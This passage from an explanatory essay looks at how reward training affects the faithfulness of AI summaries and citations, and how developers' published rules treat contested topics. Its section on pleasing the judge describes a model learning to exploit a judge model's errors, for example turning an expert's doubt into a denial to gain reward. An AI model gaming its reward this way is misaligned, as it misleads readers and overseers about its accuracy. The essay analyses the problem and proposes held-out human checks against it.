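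Rewarding correct answers doesn't seem to improve citations by itself. *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations* (2026) compared three search agents trained this way with the models they were built from. It measured how often each one cited a passage for a statement that the passage had not produced. Across four datasets, 11 of the 12 comparisons showed no clear difference. In the twelfth, the trained agent gave such citations 3 percentage points more often. One agent was also rewarded for steps in its search, but none was rewarded for citing the passage it actually used.

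### Learning to please the judge

When a model judge supplies the reward, the trained model can learn to exploit the judge's mistakes. Suppose each score is the sum of a summary's real quality and an unrelated error, both normally distributed. If *k* is the correlation between score and quality, then picking the highest-scoring of several summaries gives:

expected gain in quality = *k*² × gain in score

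With a correlation of 0.7, about half of the apparent improvement is real. The rest comes from picking summaries that the judge happened to overrate.

Training can make this worse because the model may learn what the judge overrates and do it every time. If a judge scores confident summaries higher, a model could get a higher reward by turning Chen's doubt into a denial. The judges that Ramnath and colleagues tested were close to chance at detecting changes in meaning, so a reward from such a judge might do little to prevent such distortions.

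Ri and colleagues trained their model with rewards from Qwen, then evaluated it with Mistral 7B, AlignScore and human checks of a sample. The tuned model improved on all of these measures, so it had learned more than how to score well with Qwen. But Mistral used the same coverage prompt as Qwen, and the people counted the same kind of key points. None of these checks would show whether the model had become worse at naming who holds a view.

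FairPO has less protection because it uses the same equal coverage measure to select training pairs and evaluate the results. A separate set of attributions, checked by people and kept out of training, would help in both cases. If the judge's scores kept rising while accuracy on that set stayed flat or fell, further training would be doing more harm than good.

### What developers ask of their models

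AI companies publish rules for how their models should handle contested questions. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) has Claude give balanced perspectives on controversial topics by default, though businesses can turn this off for uses such as debate practice. It tells Claude never to try to create a false impression, including through selective emphasis or technically true statements. It also treats deliberately vague answers given to avoid controversy as dishonest. According to its online edition, the document plays a crucial role in training, but Claude might not always live up to it.

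The constitution's rule against misleading people with technically true statements applies to the summary that leaves out Brandt, even though every sentence in it is true. But the rule only forbids trying to mislead, so it doesn't cover a model that confuses Chen with Duarte by mistake. The constitution also asks Claude to express as much confidence as the evidence supports, even where official scientific bodies disagree. That applies to Claude's own claims about sugar taxes, but a summary of Duarte's view should report how confident Duarte is, even if the evidence is weak.

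OpenAI's equivalent is the Model Spec. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* describes how OpenAI reorganized it in October 2026 around five values, including faithfulness to human intent, honesty and human agency. Current models do not yet fully reflect the new version, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI更新《模型规范》* (2026), a Chinese report based on Reuters. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz considers the new version similar to the old one in philosophy and practice.

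An earlier version of OpenAI's Model Spec included the rules "Assume an objective point of view" and "Present perspectives from any point of an opinion spectrum". Mowshowitz's *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0* lists both among the rules that users can override. That version also prohibited models from steering users by emphasizing some perspectives and omitting others, according to Maginative's *7 Key Takeaways from OpenAI’s New Model Spec Update*. In its example, a model asked about taxation should present the pros and cons, which it can do without naming anyone who holds those views.

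Tests of even-handedness also don't show whether a model attributes arguments to the right people. Fortune (2025) reported that Anthropic trains Claude for "political even-handedness", which includes treating competing viewpoints with equal depth and engagement. A test of this can show whether a model writes three careful paragraphs for one side and a dismissive one for the other. But if a summary swapped Adeyemi's and Duarte's names, both sides would still get the same depth. Equal depth can also produce false balance when the evidence or the experts are overwhelmingly on one side.

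*A Practical Definition of Political Neutrality for AI* (Stray, 2025) proposes a standard called maximum equal approval, in which people on each side judge whether an answer fairly includes their perspective. As many people as possible on each side should approve of the answer, and the approval rate should be the same on both sides.

This comes closer to checking attribution, since people are good at noticing misstatements of their own views. But supporters of the tax might approve of a summary that presents Adeyemi's opinion as that of all economists. If the standard is applied strictly, an answer that 65% of each side approves of would also rank above one approved by 90% of one side and 70% of the other, although both sides like the second better. The standard also assumes that people belong to sides, which doesn't fit Brandt or Chen.

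With four named experts, a simpler test would be to ask each of them whether the summary states their position correctly, including how certain they are. Their corrections could then become training pairs, with the corrected summary as the chosen answer and the model's original as the rejected one.
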